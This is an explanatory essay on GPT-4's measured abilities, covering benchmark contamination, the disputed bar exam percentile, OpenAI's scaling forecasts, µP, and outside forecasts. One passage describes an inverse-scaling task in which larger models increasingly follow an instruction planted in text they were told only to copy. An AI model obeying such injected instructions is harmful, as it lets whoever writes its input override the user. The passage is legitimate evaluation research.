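Codeforces dates its problems, which allows a cleaner test. Horace He, a software engineer, gave GPT-4 problems from the site's easy category, and it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then looked at problems from around the date when most of GPT-4's training data ends. They reported in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorized the connection.

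The samples were small, but a fall from ten out of ten to zero out of ten is far too large to be chance. A model's skill doesn't vanish within a week, and the dates fit memorization better than they fit a change in difficulty. A larger study reached a similar conclusion. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) measured how often problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, appeared on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. For problems released before the cutoff, the models passed more tests on those that appeared more often. For later problems, the study found no such association. This held for GPT-3.5 as well as GPT-4, so the memorization didn't begin with GPT-4.

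This criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI's own Codeforces rating for GPT-4, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, because the company used recent contests. That low rating is therefore more reliable than GPT-4's results on older contest problems. The criticism does weaken the case for citing success on those older problems as a sign of reasoning.

HumanEval is somewhere in between. OpenAI published its problems in July 2021, two months before the cutoff, and the contamination check found traces of a quarter of them. The small score gap between the flagged and clean problems is reassuring, but the original results did not include a version of HumanEval written after the cutoff.

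Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 tested it on 100 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. The problems were all posted after 8 October 2022, by which time OpenAI had finished pretraining the model. GPT-4 solved 38 at the first attempt, and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, solved 19. The doubling looks like a real gain in coding ability, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 can solve original problems. LeetCode doesn't select its questions for novelty, and people often post questions they were asked in interviews, so some of the problems could have been on the web for years in another form. This may also be why GPT-4 did so much better on new LeetCode problems than on new Codeforces ones, whose writers try to avoid familiar puzzles.

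### The bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is the test most American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues ran the test of GPT-4 that OpenAI relied on, described in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, and OpenAI reported the total of 298 as a score in the top 10% of test-takers.

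Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of OpenAI's 90th percentile figure. OpenAI gives sources for its other percentiles but not this one, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. A footnote in an early draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues mentioned a chart from a recent exam that is generally available online. The chart that fits is from the February 2019 Illinois exam and puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

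Most people take the bar exam in July, after finishing law school, and the February group includes many who failed and are trying again. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. The median score in the Illinois charts, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Beating 90% of the February group is therefore easier than beating 90% of everyone who takes the exam over a year.

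Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time test takers. He doubled their average multiple-choice score of 143.8 to get an average total of 287.6, because examiners scale the written half to match the multiple-choice half. He then assumed that totals follow a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass rate. A value of about 35 points reproduces his figures. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

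| Compared with | GPT-4, whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half | GPT-3.5, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th | 2nd |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0th |

The abstract of his paper gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the last comparison. In his conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

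Katz and Bommarito rejected his conclusion when the draft appeared. They said in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic, when law students may have learned more. Neither point addresses the objection about February. GPT-4 still ranks 22 points lower on Martínez's July chart, which also predates the pandemic (2018). The 90th percentile fairly describes GPT-4's rank in one weak group of candidates, but OpenAI was wrong to present it as a rank among test-takers in general.

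The written half is the less reliable part of the score. Official graders use a detailed guide for each question, undergo training, and practice on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays themselves by comparing them with successful candidates' answers, which Maryland had published without their marks. The graders were lawyers but didn't report any training in bar grading, and at first they knew whose answers they were marking. They later gave samples to independent lawyers who didn't know. Martínez concluded that nobody can be confident an official examiner would have given 140. GPT-4's strong result is also odd because its marks on AP English and GRE Writing had not changed, though bar essays reward knowledge of the law more than style.

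GPT-4 would still pass the bar exam if its written score were moderately too high, but the claim that it outperforms most new lawyers is less secure. Lowering the written score by ten points would reduce its total to 288, about average for a first-time taker. To fall below the usual pass mark of 270, it would need a written score under 112, which is around the fourth percentile.

GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half closely matched the original result when Martínez ran the questions 50 times under ten combinations of settings. It got 75.6% right, against 75.7% in the original runs. The prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored introduction, or about 150 and 164 points on the exam's scale. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test takers, which is a reason not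 to treat any single score as the model's ability. But GPT-3.5 scored only about 116 on this half, more than 30 points below GPT-4 with its worst prompt.

Most of the jump on the bar exam also remains when the models are compared only with first-time takers. OpenAI's figures imply a rise of 80 percentile points, from the 10th to the 90th, while the rise among first-time takers is 60 points, from the 2nd to the 62nd. Martínez himself calls GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 "clearly an impressive leap".

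### Exams and problems the models could not have read

The bar exam was probably new to GPT-4, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as the exception among the exams OpenAI used. Other researchers have since used questions published after the training data ended. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 on the exams that Polish doctors take to qualify as specialists. The Polish chamber of physicians had released these on 3 April 2023. GPT-3.5 passed none of them, and the GPT-4 models passed most.

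The released files could not have been in the training data for GPT-3.5 or the older GPT-4 model. The newer GPT-4 model's training data ran to December 2023, so a leak is possible, although the files were compressed and the answers were in separate documents from the questions. Doctors may also have discussed some questions online before the release, which could have helped either model a little but can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 failed every exam and GPT-4 passed most.

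In 2024, the company Scale AI tested many models on GSM-8K and on GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new math problems that it had people write to match GSM-8K in style and difficulty. Several families of open models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests they had memorized the old ones. The GPT models showed little or no drop, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM-8K by memorizing the test. The comparison doesn't measure how much GPT-4 gained from practicing on GSM-8K's training set, since that practice would also help with new problems of the same kind.

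Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection that would apply even if every question were new. They argue that a model trained on a large part of the web has always seen something close to any exam question, so it can answer with shallower reasoning than a human needs. Professional exams make this worse because they test subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, more than job skills. Martínez adds that GPT-4 is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. These are good reasons to ignore the percentiles when judging whether GPT-4 can do a lawyer's work.

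They are weaker reasons to doubt the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 was trained on text from roughly the same years, had the same open-book advantage, and still failed the bar exam and every one of the Polish tests. GPT-4 was much better at whatever mixture of recall and reasoning these exams reward, but only a little better on new contest problems, where recall helps least.

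## What did OpenAI predict about GPT-4 before its training finished?

OpenAI published two forecasts about GPT-4, one of its loss and one of its pass rate on a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated them from much smaller models and reports that both were close to the actual results. It published no forecast for the bar exam, MMLU, or the other exams and benchmarks on which GPT-4 improved greatly.

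The forecasts began as an engineering tool. A developer can train a small model dozens of times to find the best settings, but a run the size of GPT-4's costs tens of millions of dollars, too much to repeat until the settings are right. OpenAI therefore wanted a training system that behaved the same way at every size. Its announcement post, *GPT-4*, describes two years spent rebuilding that system, with GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" that exposed some bugs. GPT-4 then became the first large model whose training performance the company could predict accurately in advance, which implies that it had not managed this for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Engineers could also check the big run against the forecasts, since a final loss well above the forecast would have pointed to a fault.

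### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted the kind of formula that Henighan and colleagues had used in 2020, a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. The constants a, b and c are fitted to the losses of the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. For GPT-4, C is 1, so the forecast loss is a + c.

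An invented example shows how the fit works. Suppose three small runs reach losses of 5, 3 and 2 bits per word. (A model that gives the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of 2 bits.)

| Share of full compute | Loss | Loss above a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/100 (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
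| 1 (extrapolated) | 1.25 | 0.25 |

With a floor of 1, the rest of the loss halves each time compute grows a hundredfold. The full-size run is two more hundredfold steps away, so the forecast loss is 1.25. A plain power law with no floor, drawn through the last two small runs, would forecast 0.89.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third run's loss had been 2.05 instead of 2, the best-fitting floor would be 1.19 and the forecast would be 1.38. A 2.5% error in one small run would have become an 11% error at full size. Many small runs and a measure with little random variation therefore help, and OpenAI says it forecast loss because loss has low noise.

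OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. This protects the result from the contamination that affects the exam scores, at least for text copied word for word. Because the code is private, outsiders cannot repeat the test. OpenAI published no equivalent forecast for ordinary prose.

OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began and says it used no partial results from the run. This matters because the loss halfway through a run is enough to predict the final loss fairly closely. If OpenAI's account is right, the company could have made the same forecast before training started.

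### How much smaller were the small models?

OpenAI's clearest description of the small models is in the GPT-4 announcement, which gives 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 for the loss forecast and 1,000 times less for the programming forecast. The abstract of the technical report has a weaker claim that covers both, that the models used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The body of the report first gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 times less, then "at most 10,000x less" for loss and "at most 1,000×" less for programming. The phrase "at most 10,000x less" can't be meant literally, because it would allow a model trained with half of GPT-4's compute, which the abstract rules out.

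The two graphs are consistent with this reading. The compute axis on the loss graph runs from about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute up to GPT-4's, and the one on the programming graph starts at about a millionth. In both, the dotted prediction line is fitted only to the smaller models.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A ten-thousandth of that is 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 150 times less than GPT-3 used, and enough to train a model with about 4 billion parameters under DeepMind's 2022 advice. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware wear and energy. At that rate, the smaller model would cost about $4,000, so OpenAI could afford many such runs.

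The extrapolation was still long. Between a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the full amount, loss falls by 37% under Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula and by 19% under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Both formulas describe English text, not code.

It is hard to tell from the graph how accurate the forecast was. OpenAI calls the accuracy high but doesn't give the predicted or actual loss as a number, so readers have to compare a dot with a line on an axis that runs from 1 to 6 bits per word. A miss of 0.05 bits would be about 1% of the height of that axis. On the invented curve above, a run with less than a third of the compute would reach a loss of 1.30 instead of 1.25. Because loss changes so slowly with compute, a forecast can look almost perfect on the graph and still be wrong by an amount that would matter to the people paying for the run.

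### The programming forecast

Loss means little to people choosing or regulating a model, so OpenAI also tried to forecast ability, measured on the Python problems in HumanEval. A model's answers to the same problem can vary between attempts, so each problem has a pass rate, the share of attempts that pass its tests.

Pass rates don't follow a power law, since they can't go above 100%. OpenAI found that a transformed version of them does, approximately:

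average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The average is over a group of problems, and α and k are positive fitted constants. A problem that the model always solves contributes 0, one it solves half the time contributes 0.69, and one it solves once in a hundred attempts contributes 4.6. The average is much like a loss, but over problems instead of tokens. Raising e to the power of minus the average gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is never higher than their ordinary average.

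Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average is 3.2 for a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the full compute and 1.6 for one trained with a thousandth. The forecaster has only these two results. The average halved when compute grew tenfold, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, it will reach 0.2 at full compute. The last two columns of the table show what happens if it instead shrinks by a factor of 1.8 at each later step.

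| Share of full compute | Average if it halves | Typical pass rate | Average if it shrinks by 1.8 | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 3.2 | 4% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.89 | 41% |
| 1/10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.49 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.27 | 76% |

The forecast falls only from 82% to 76% because pass rates flatten out near 100%, where large errors in the exponent have small effects. The same error would change the forecast more on harder problems. If the average at a thousandth of the compute were 3.2, for example, the forecast would fall from 67% to 58%.

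The table also shows how a smooth formula can produce what users experience as a leap. The success rate rises smoothly from one in five for the model at a thousandth of the compute to four in five for the full-size model.

OpenAI says it registered predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval results before training ended, using only information available before training began. In the published graph, the prediction closely matches the result for a group of 23 problems.

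### What the programming forecast left out

The method requires every small model to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure, since estimating a rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

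The 23 problems on the graph are the third-easiest group, about a seventh of the benchmark. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, with the main exception that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI doesn't explain the miss or give its size. One possible cause is that the formula has no floor, so it predicts that failures on easy problems will nearly disappear, while a few ambiguous instructions or faulty tests would be enough to keep some. The miss might be small in practice. If the forecast were 99% and the result 95%, the average in the formula would be off by a factor of five, but the pass rate by only four percentage points.

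The 15 missing problems matter more for the argument about scaling, because people most want to forecast the cases that small models can't solve. OpenAI hypothesizes that the same relationship holds for every problem in the set, but it could not test this on problems that its small models never solved. The method can predict how quickly an unreliable skill will become reliable, but not when a skill that small models lack altogether will appear. GPT-4's overall score of 67.0% on HumanEval includes the 15 hardest problems, so OpenAI does not claim to have predicted it.

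Exam scores would be even harder to predict. Exams mix many kinds of question, and OpenAI gave most of them to the post-trained model, whose behavior depends on a stage of training that the two formulas don't cover. OpenAI may have attempted other forecasts without publishing them, so we can't tell whether the two it published are typical. No one outside the company saw these two until March 2023, seven months after pretraining ended, so we have only OpenAI's word for when it made them. There is no particular reason to doubt its account, which includes a failure. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs started, which would be a stricter standard than it met for GPT-4.

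### Hindsight Neglect, a trend that reversed

OpenAI also published an example of something it could not forecast. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

One winner was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a person was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the answer is that he decided badly. In another, a player takes a bet with good odds and wins, and the answer is that the player decided well. The final question is about David, who has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. He was wrong to take the bet, because it loses about $47 on average. All the human checkers agreed with the task's answers.

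In all ten examples, the bet with good odds won and the bet with bad odds lost, so "Did he win?" has the same answer as "Was it a good bet?" A model that learns the easier rule, judging a bet by whether it won, gets every example right but the final question wrong.

*Inverse Scaling*, the contest's paper, reports that models of all families start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² FLOP of training compute. In OpenAI's graph, accuracy falls across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but jumps to 100% for GPT-4, so extrapolating from the four earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

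Google researchers had already seen such reversals in another family of language models, PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the 11 winning tasks. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. On this account, small models can do neither and answer at random, medium-sized models do the distractor and so are wrong more often than chance, and large models do the intended task. This explanation fits Hindsight Neglect well, but they call it speculative and did not test it.

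A forecaster limited to small models would have had almost no useful evidence. By Epoch's estimate, 10²² FLOP is about one two-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Models trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would mostly still have scored around chance, and the largest models in the HumanEval forecast would only just have entered the decline. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval also could not have described the pattern, because αC^(−k) can only rise or only fall as C grows.

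Performance can also rise with scale and then fall, as it did on another of the contest's tasks. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any instructions in them, but one of the sentences is an instruction, such as a request to list the Seven Dwarves. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP as they learned to copy the pattern, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the planted one. The decline began at roughly a twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so small runs would have shown mostly improvement.

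OpenAI's graph shows only Hindsight Neglect, but the contest's organizers received GPT-4 results for five other tasks through private correspondence. GPT-4 improved on three and had mixed results on one. On the fifth, Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Memo Trap tests whether a model can write altered versions of well-known phrases. For example, one prompt is an instruction to write a quote ending in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct answer is "heavy", but models that have memorized the saying tend to write "fonder".

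The organizers were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors, and whether the version tested on Hindsight Neglect had already undergone RLHF. Its perfect score might therefore be partly due to a new training method or to post-training. The PaLM result is better evidence that size alone can reverse the trend, because the PaLM models shared a training method and the largest also recovered strongly on this task.

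### Why small runs can predict large ones

A small model is a useful guide to a large one only if both train well, which was hard to achieve for years. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the scale of the random initial parameters. The best settings for a small network are often bad for a large one. In an image classification experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a network's layers from 256 to 8,192 units, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. At the narrow network's best learning rate, the wide network performed very poorly or failed to train.

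Each unit in a network sums contributions from all the units in the layer before it. At the start of training the parameters are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If each is about 1 in size, 100 of them typically sum to around 10, and 10,000 sum to around 100. Standard setups allow for this growth. But a training step pushes many parameters in a coordinated direction, so the resulting changes add up instead of cancelling, and 100 changes of size 1 sum to 100 while 10,000 sum to 10,000. In a setup designed for random sums, the effect of each step therefore grows with the width of the network until the output blows up.

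Lowering the learning rate for the whole network prevents the blow-up, but the parameters that represent words, which don't have this growth, then barely learn. Yang and colleagues instead set the size of the initial weights and the learning rate separately for each kind of layer. Both depend on the network's width, so that every layer changes at about the same speed at any width. Under this setup, called maximal update parametrization, or µP, the best settings change little as the network widens, so a developer can find them on a small model and copy them to a large one.

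Yang and colleagues tested this on several models, and the table shows three of the tests. A higher BLEU score means a machine translation more closely matches a human one.

| Model used to find the settings | Model that received them | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | Translation model, 40 million | Median BLEU 35.33 | 35.00 after tuning the large model directly with the same total compute |
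| 13 million | BERT-large, 350 million | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| 40 million | A GPT-3 design, 6.7 billion | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with GPT-3's original settings |

In the translation and BERT tests, copying the settings without µP made training fail. In the GPT-3 test, the search for settings used only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The resulting model did about as well across the evaluations as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is twice its size. The researchers found afterwards that their retrained baseline used a different form of attention (the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other) from the new model. They also had to store the new model's numbers more precisely to stop training from failing, and lacked the resources to rerun the baseline in the same way. Some of the gain could come from these differences.

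If a large run's settings are wrong, its loss will be higher than the loss forecast from well-tuned small runs, even if the scaling law is correct. µP removes much of that risk. Under µP, wider networks also did at least as well as narrower ones at nearly every point in training, up to a width of 32,768 in a GPT-3-style model with four layers. Under the standard setup, a wider network sometimes did worse.

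Yang and colleagues had a theoretical argument for copying settings across network width, but relied on experiments for depth, batch size, sequence length and training time. The best initial parameter scale did not transfer well across depth, and settings that guard against overfitting did not transfer at all. The method is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a fairly small model size while the loss keeps improving with scale. They saw this in their experiments but could not explain it.

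OpenAI probably used something like this for GPT-4 but has never confirmed it. Five of the paper's authors worked on GPT-4's pretraining, including Jakub Pachocki, who led pretraining overall and its optimization work, and David Farhi, who managed the optimization team. The announcement mentions improved "theoretical foundations". But OpenAI cites the paper only in a block of more than thirty references and has not disclosed the training method, so it is unknown how closely GPT-4 followed the paper.

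### The forecasts hold the recipe fixed

OpenAI says that it trained the small models in the loss forecast with the same methodology as GPT-4. The forecast would not have worked otherwise, because a different data mix or architecture has its own curve, with its own values of a, b and c. The forecast's success is therefore evidence that GPT-4's methodology scaled as expected over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but not evidence about how that methodology compares with GPT-3's.

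The invented curve from earlier gives a loss of 1.25 at full compute and 1.47 at a seventieth of it, which is about what GPT-3 used. Two possible histories, identical except for how good the old recipe was, illustrate the difference.

| | Old recipe, 1/70 of the compute | New recipe, 1/70 of the compute | New recipe, full compute | Share of the total fall due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe nearly as good | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 90% |
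| Old recipe much worse | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 30% |

The forecast for the large model is 1.25 in both cases, which is exactly right. Compute accounts for almost all of the improvement over the old model in the first case but less than a third in the second, so an accurate forecast isn't evidence for one case over the other.

The forecasts therefore don't prove that scale produced the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They do support a narrower claim that matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a large run. Once a developer has fixed its recipe, it can use small experiments to predict roughly what loss a run thousands of times larger will reach. Other teams have since tried the same with published data. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2020, because OpenAI had not yet built the system that GPT-4 trained on. Forecasting a model several years away also requires guessing its recipe.

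OpenAI's fitted curve implies the loss that GPT-4's recipe would reach with GPT-3's compute. If OpenAI had also published GPT-3's loss on the same code, the difference would show how much the recipe had improved, at least for predicting code. This would have helped to separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of more compute.

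## What had outsiders forecast for GPT-4, and how close were they?

OpenAI made its forecasts from small models that shared GPT-4's methodology. Outsiders had neither the methodology nor the small models, so they worked from published results for older systems. Unlike OpenAI, they forecast how well the best models would score on MMLU. Their record gives some idea of how much of GPT-4's improvement people could have expected from public information.

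### From compute to an exam score

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, *GPT-4 Predictions* appeared on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often write about AI. The post forecasts GPT-4's MMLU score from a guess about the model's training compute.

The forecaster assumed that OpenAI had run between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, at 160 trillion operations per second each. The median estimate was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute, and half of the estimates fell between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, so the forecaster assumed the same 175 billion parameters. Following DeepMind's advice on data, the forecaster also assumed 4 trillion training tokens, up from 300 billion for GPT-3. DeepMind's fitted formula then gave a loss of 1.87, down from 2.00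 for GPT-3.

Converting loss to MMLU was the weakest step, because no theory connects the two. The forecaster took five models with known MMLU scores, calculated a loss for each, and fitted a straight line. Refitting the line to those five models gives the last column of this table.

| Model | Calculated loss | Actual MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
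| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | 86.4% | 78.9% |

The forecaster evaluated the prediction in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (2023), which gives it as 79.4% instead of 78.9%. The 79.4% forecast was seven points too low. The forecaster calculated this as an error of 8.1% relative to the actual score and called the forecast fairly accurate.

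A commenter objected that this is the wrong way to score a forecast when the result is close to 100%. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it did get wrong. Another commenter gave the example of a system that is forecast to score 91% and scores 99%. The error in accuracy is only about 8%, but the system makes one mistake in a hundred instead of nine. The forecaster replied that nobody knew beforehand that GPT-4 would get near the top of the scale, since GPT-3 had scored only 43.9%.

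Both calculations are correct, and there are other reasonable ones. The best published MMLU score before GPT-4 was 75.2%, from a fine-tuned version of PaLM.

| Way of scoring the 79.4% forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Miss as a share of GPT-4's actual score | 8% |
| Wrong answers forecast, compared with actual wrong answers | 51% more |
| Share of the rise since GPT-3 that the forecast captured | 84% |
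| Share of the rise above the previous record that it captured | 38% |

The 8% figure is the least informative, because a forecast of no progress beyond the 75.2% record would have been off by only 13%. The forecast included most of the gain since GPT-3, but much of that gain was already public by February 2023, and the forecast included less than half of the remainder.

### Where the LessWrong forecast went wrong

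The compute forecast missed by more than the MMLU forecast. Epoch AI's estimate at the time of the retrospective was about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the median forecast. The number of chips explains most of the difference. The middle of the forecaster's ranges is about 5,500 chips for two and a half months, while the secondhand figures behind Epoch's estimate imply about 25,000 chips for three months. The chips probably ran about a third slower than the forecaster assumed, which offset some of the error.

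A better guess about compute would have made the MMLU forecast nearly correct. With Epoch's compute estimate, DeepMind's formula gives a loss of about 1.83, and the line through the five models then predicts a score of roughly 87%, close to the actual 86.4%. This is some evidence that the method was sound and the input was wrong. But the line misses GPT-3's score by almost nine points, so a match within one point is partly luck. The line also reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, while the formula allows the loss to fall to 1.69, so the method would soon have predicted scores above 100%.

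The retrospective also concludes that the forecast of GPT-4's loss was fairly accurate, but this is harder to support. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's loss on ordinary text, so the forecaster inferred a value of 1.85 from the MMLU score by using the line in reverse, which isn't an independent check. OpenAI's graph shows a loss of about 1.2 bits per word, but that is for its private code and isn't comparable. The forecaster also converted this figure to nats, the unit in DeepMind's formula, in the wrong direction, getting 1.73 instead of 0.83.

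The other predictions had mixed results. The forecaster expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 also accepts images. The forecaster also predicted that GPT-4 would read 8,192 tokens at a time, which was right for one version, though another could read 32,768. A further prediction was that human judges would not be able to tell GPT-4's writing from a person's, but the only evidence for this in the retrospective was personal impressions.

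Strictly speaking, the forecaster was estimating an unpublished fact rather than making a forecast, because OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 six months before the post appeared. The retrospective's suggestion that the same forecast could have been made in early 2021 with little loss of accuracy seems wrong, because DeepMind's formula dates from March 2022 and four of the five models on the line came out after early 2021.

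### Extrapolating GPT-3's own results

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), months after GPT-3's release. The GPT-3 paper reported scores for eight model sizes on eleven categories of test, and he extrapolated those scores to larger models.

Finnveden first put the tests on a common scale, where 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the best achievable score. On WinoGrande, for example, guessing gets 50%. If the maximum is 100%, GPT-3's 77.7% becomes 0.55 and GPT-4's 87.5% becomes 0.75. He then plotted scores in each category against the model's loss instead of its size. A trend in size would have been misleading because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones. He used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to calculate how much data and how many parameters a model would need to reach a given loss.

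Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the points. A straight line assumes that scores keep rising at a constant rate as the logarithm of the loss falls, while an S-curve assumes that the rise slows after the halfway mark. He thought the lines would be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves were the better median guess, though more likely to be too low than too high. He admitted that it is hard to tell where an S-curve bends until well past the bend.

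Most categories improved at similar rates. Arithmetic and word unscrambling were exceptions, where scores barely moved among the small models and then rose quickly. Adversarial NLI was another exception. Its writers chose questions that earlier language models got wrong, and even the largest GPT-3 had only begun to improve on them.

Finnveden could first check his extrapolations a little over a year later, in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM. Google had trained it on 780 billion tokens, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), he added PaLM's scores to the curves he had fitted to GPT-3 alone. He did the same in 2023 for PaLM-2, using leaked figures for its size, and for GPT-4, using an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

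| Model | Ahead of the curve | On the curve | Behind the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tasks) | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Completing passages, working out what pronouns refer to, factual questions |
| GPT-4 | AI2 Reasoning Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP |

PaLM-2's results followed nearly the same pattern as PaLM's, and the average was close to the curve for all three models. Finnveden still judged that PaLM and perhaps GPT-4 had done slightly worse than expected, because both had better training methods than GPT-3, and GPT-4 also had fine-tuning. On these tests, the gains look like little more than what GPT-3's trend would predict for a larger compute budget.

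This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI reported GPT-4's score on only four of the more than twenty tests in the original exercise. Two of the four were nearly solved, so GPT-4 had little room to beat the curve. Finnveden had also refitted his 2020 curves by 2023, adding PaLM and switching from the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to DeepMind's. The switch alone made the forecast more optimistic about what a given amount of compute would achieve, so his 2020 curves would have predicted lower scores for a model with GPT-4's compute. He had also written in 2020 that models were unlikely to beat many of these tests within the next hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4 used perhaps 70 times GPT-3's compute and scored over 95% on two of them.

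### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Finnveden's tests mostly predate GPT-3. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, chose harder ones. In August 2021 he commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests, MMLU and MATH, were for language models. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The other two tested image and video recognition.

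| Test, June 2022 | Contest forecast | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. On MATH, the contest's forecasters predicted a score of 21% for June 2023 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt thought even this was too optimistic when he first saw it. By early 2025, models were scoring about 97% on a 500-problem subset of the test.

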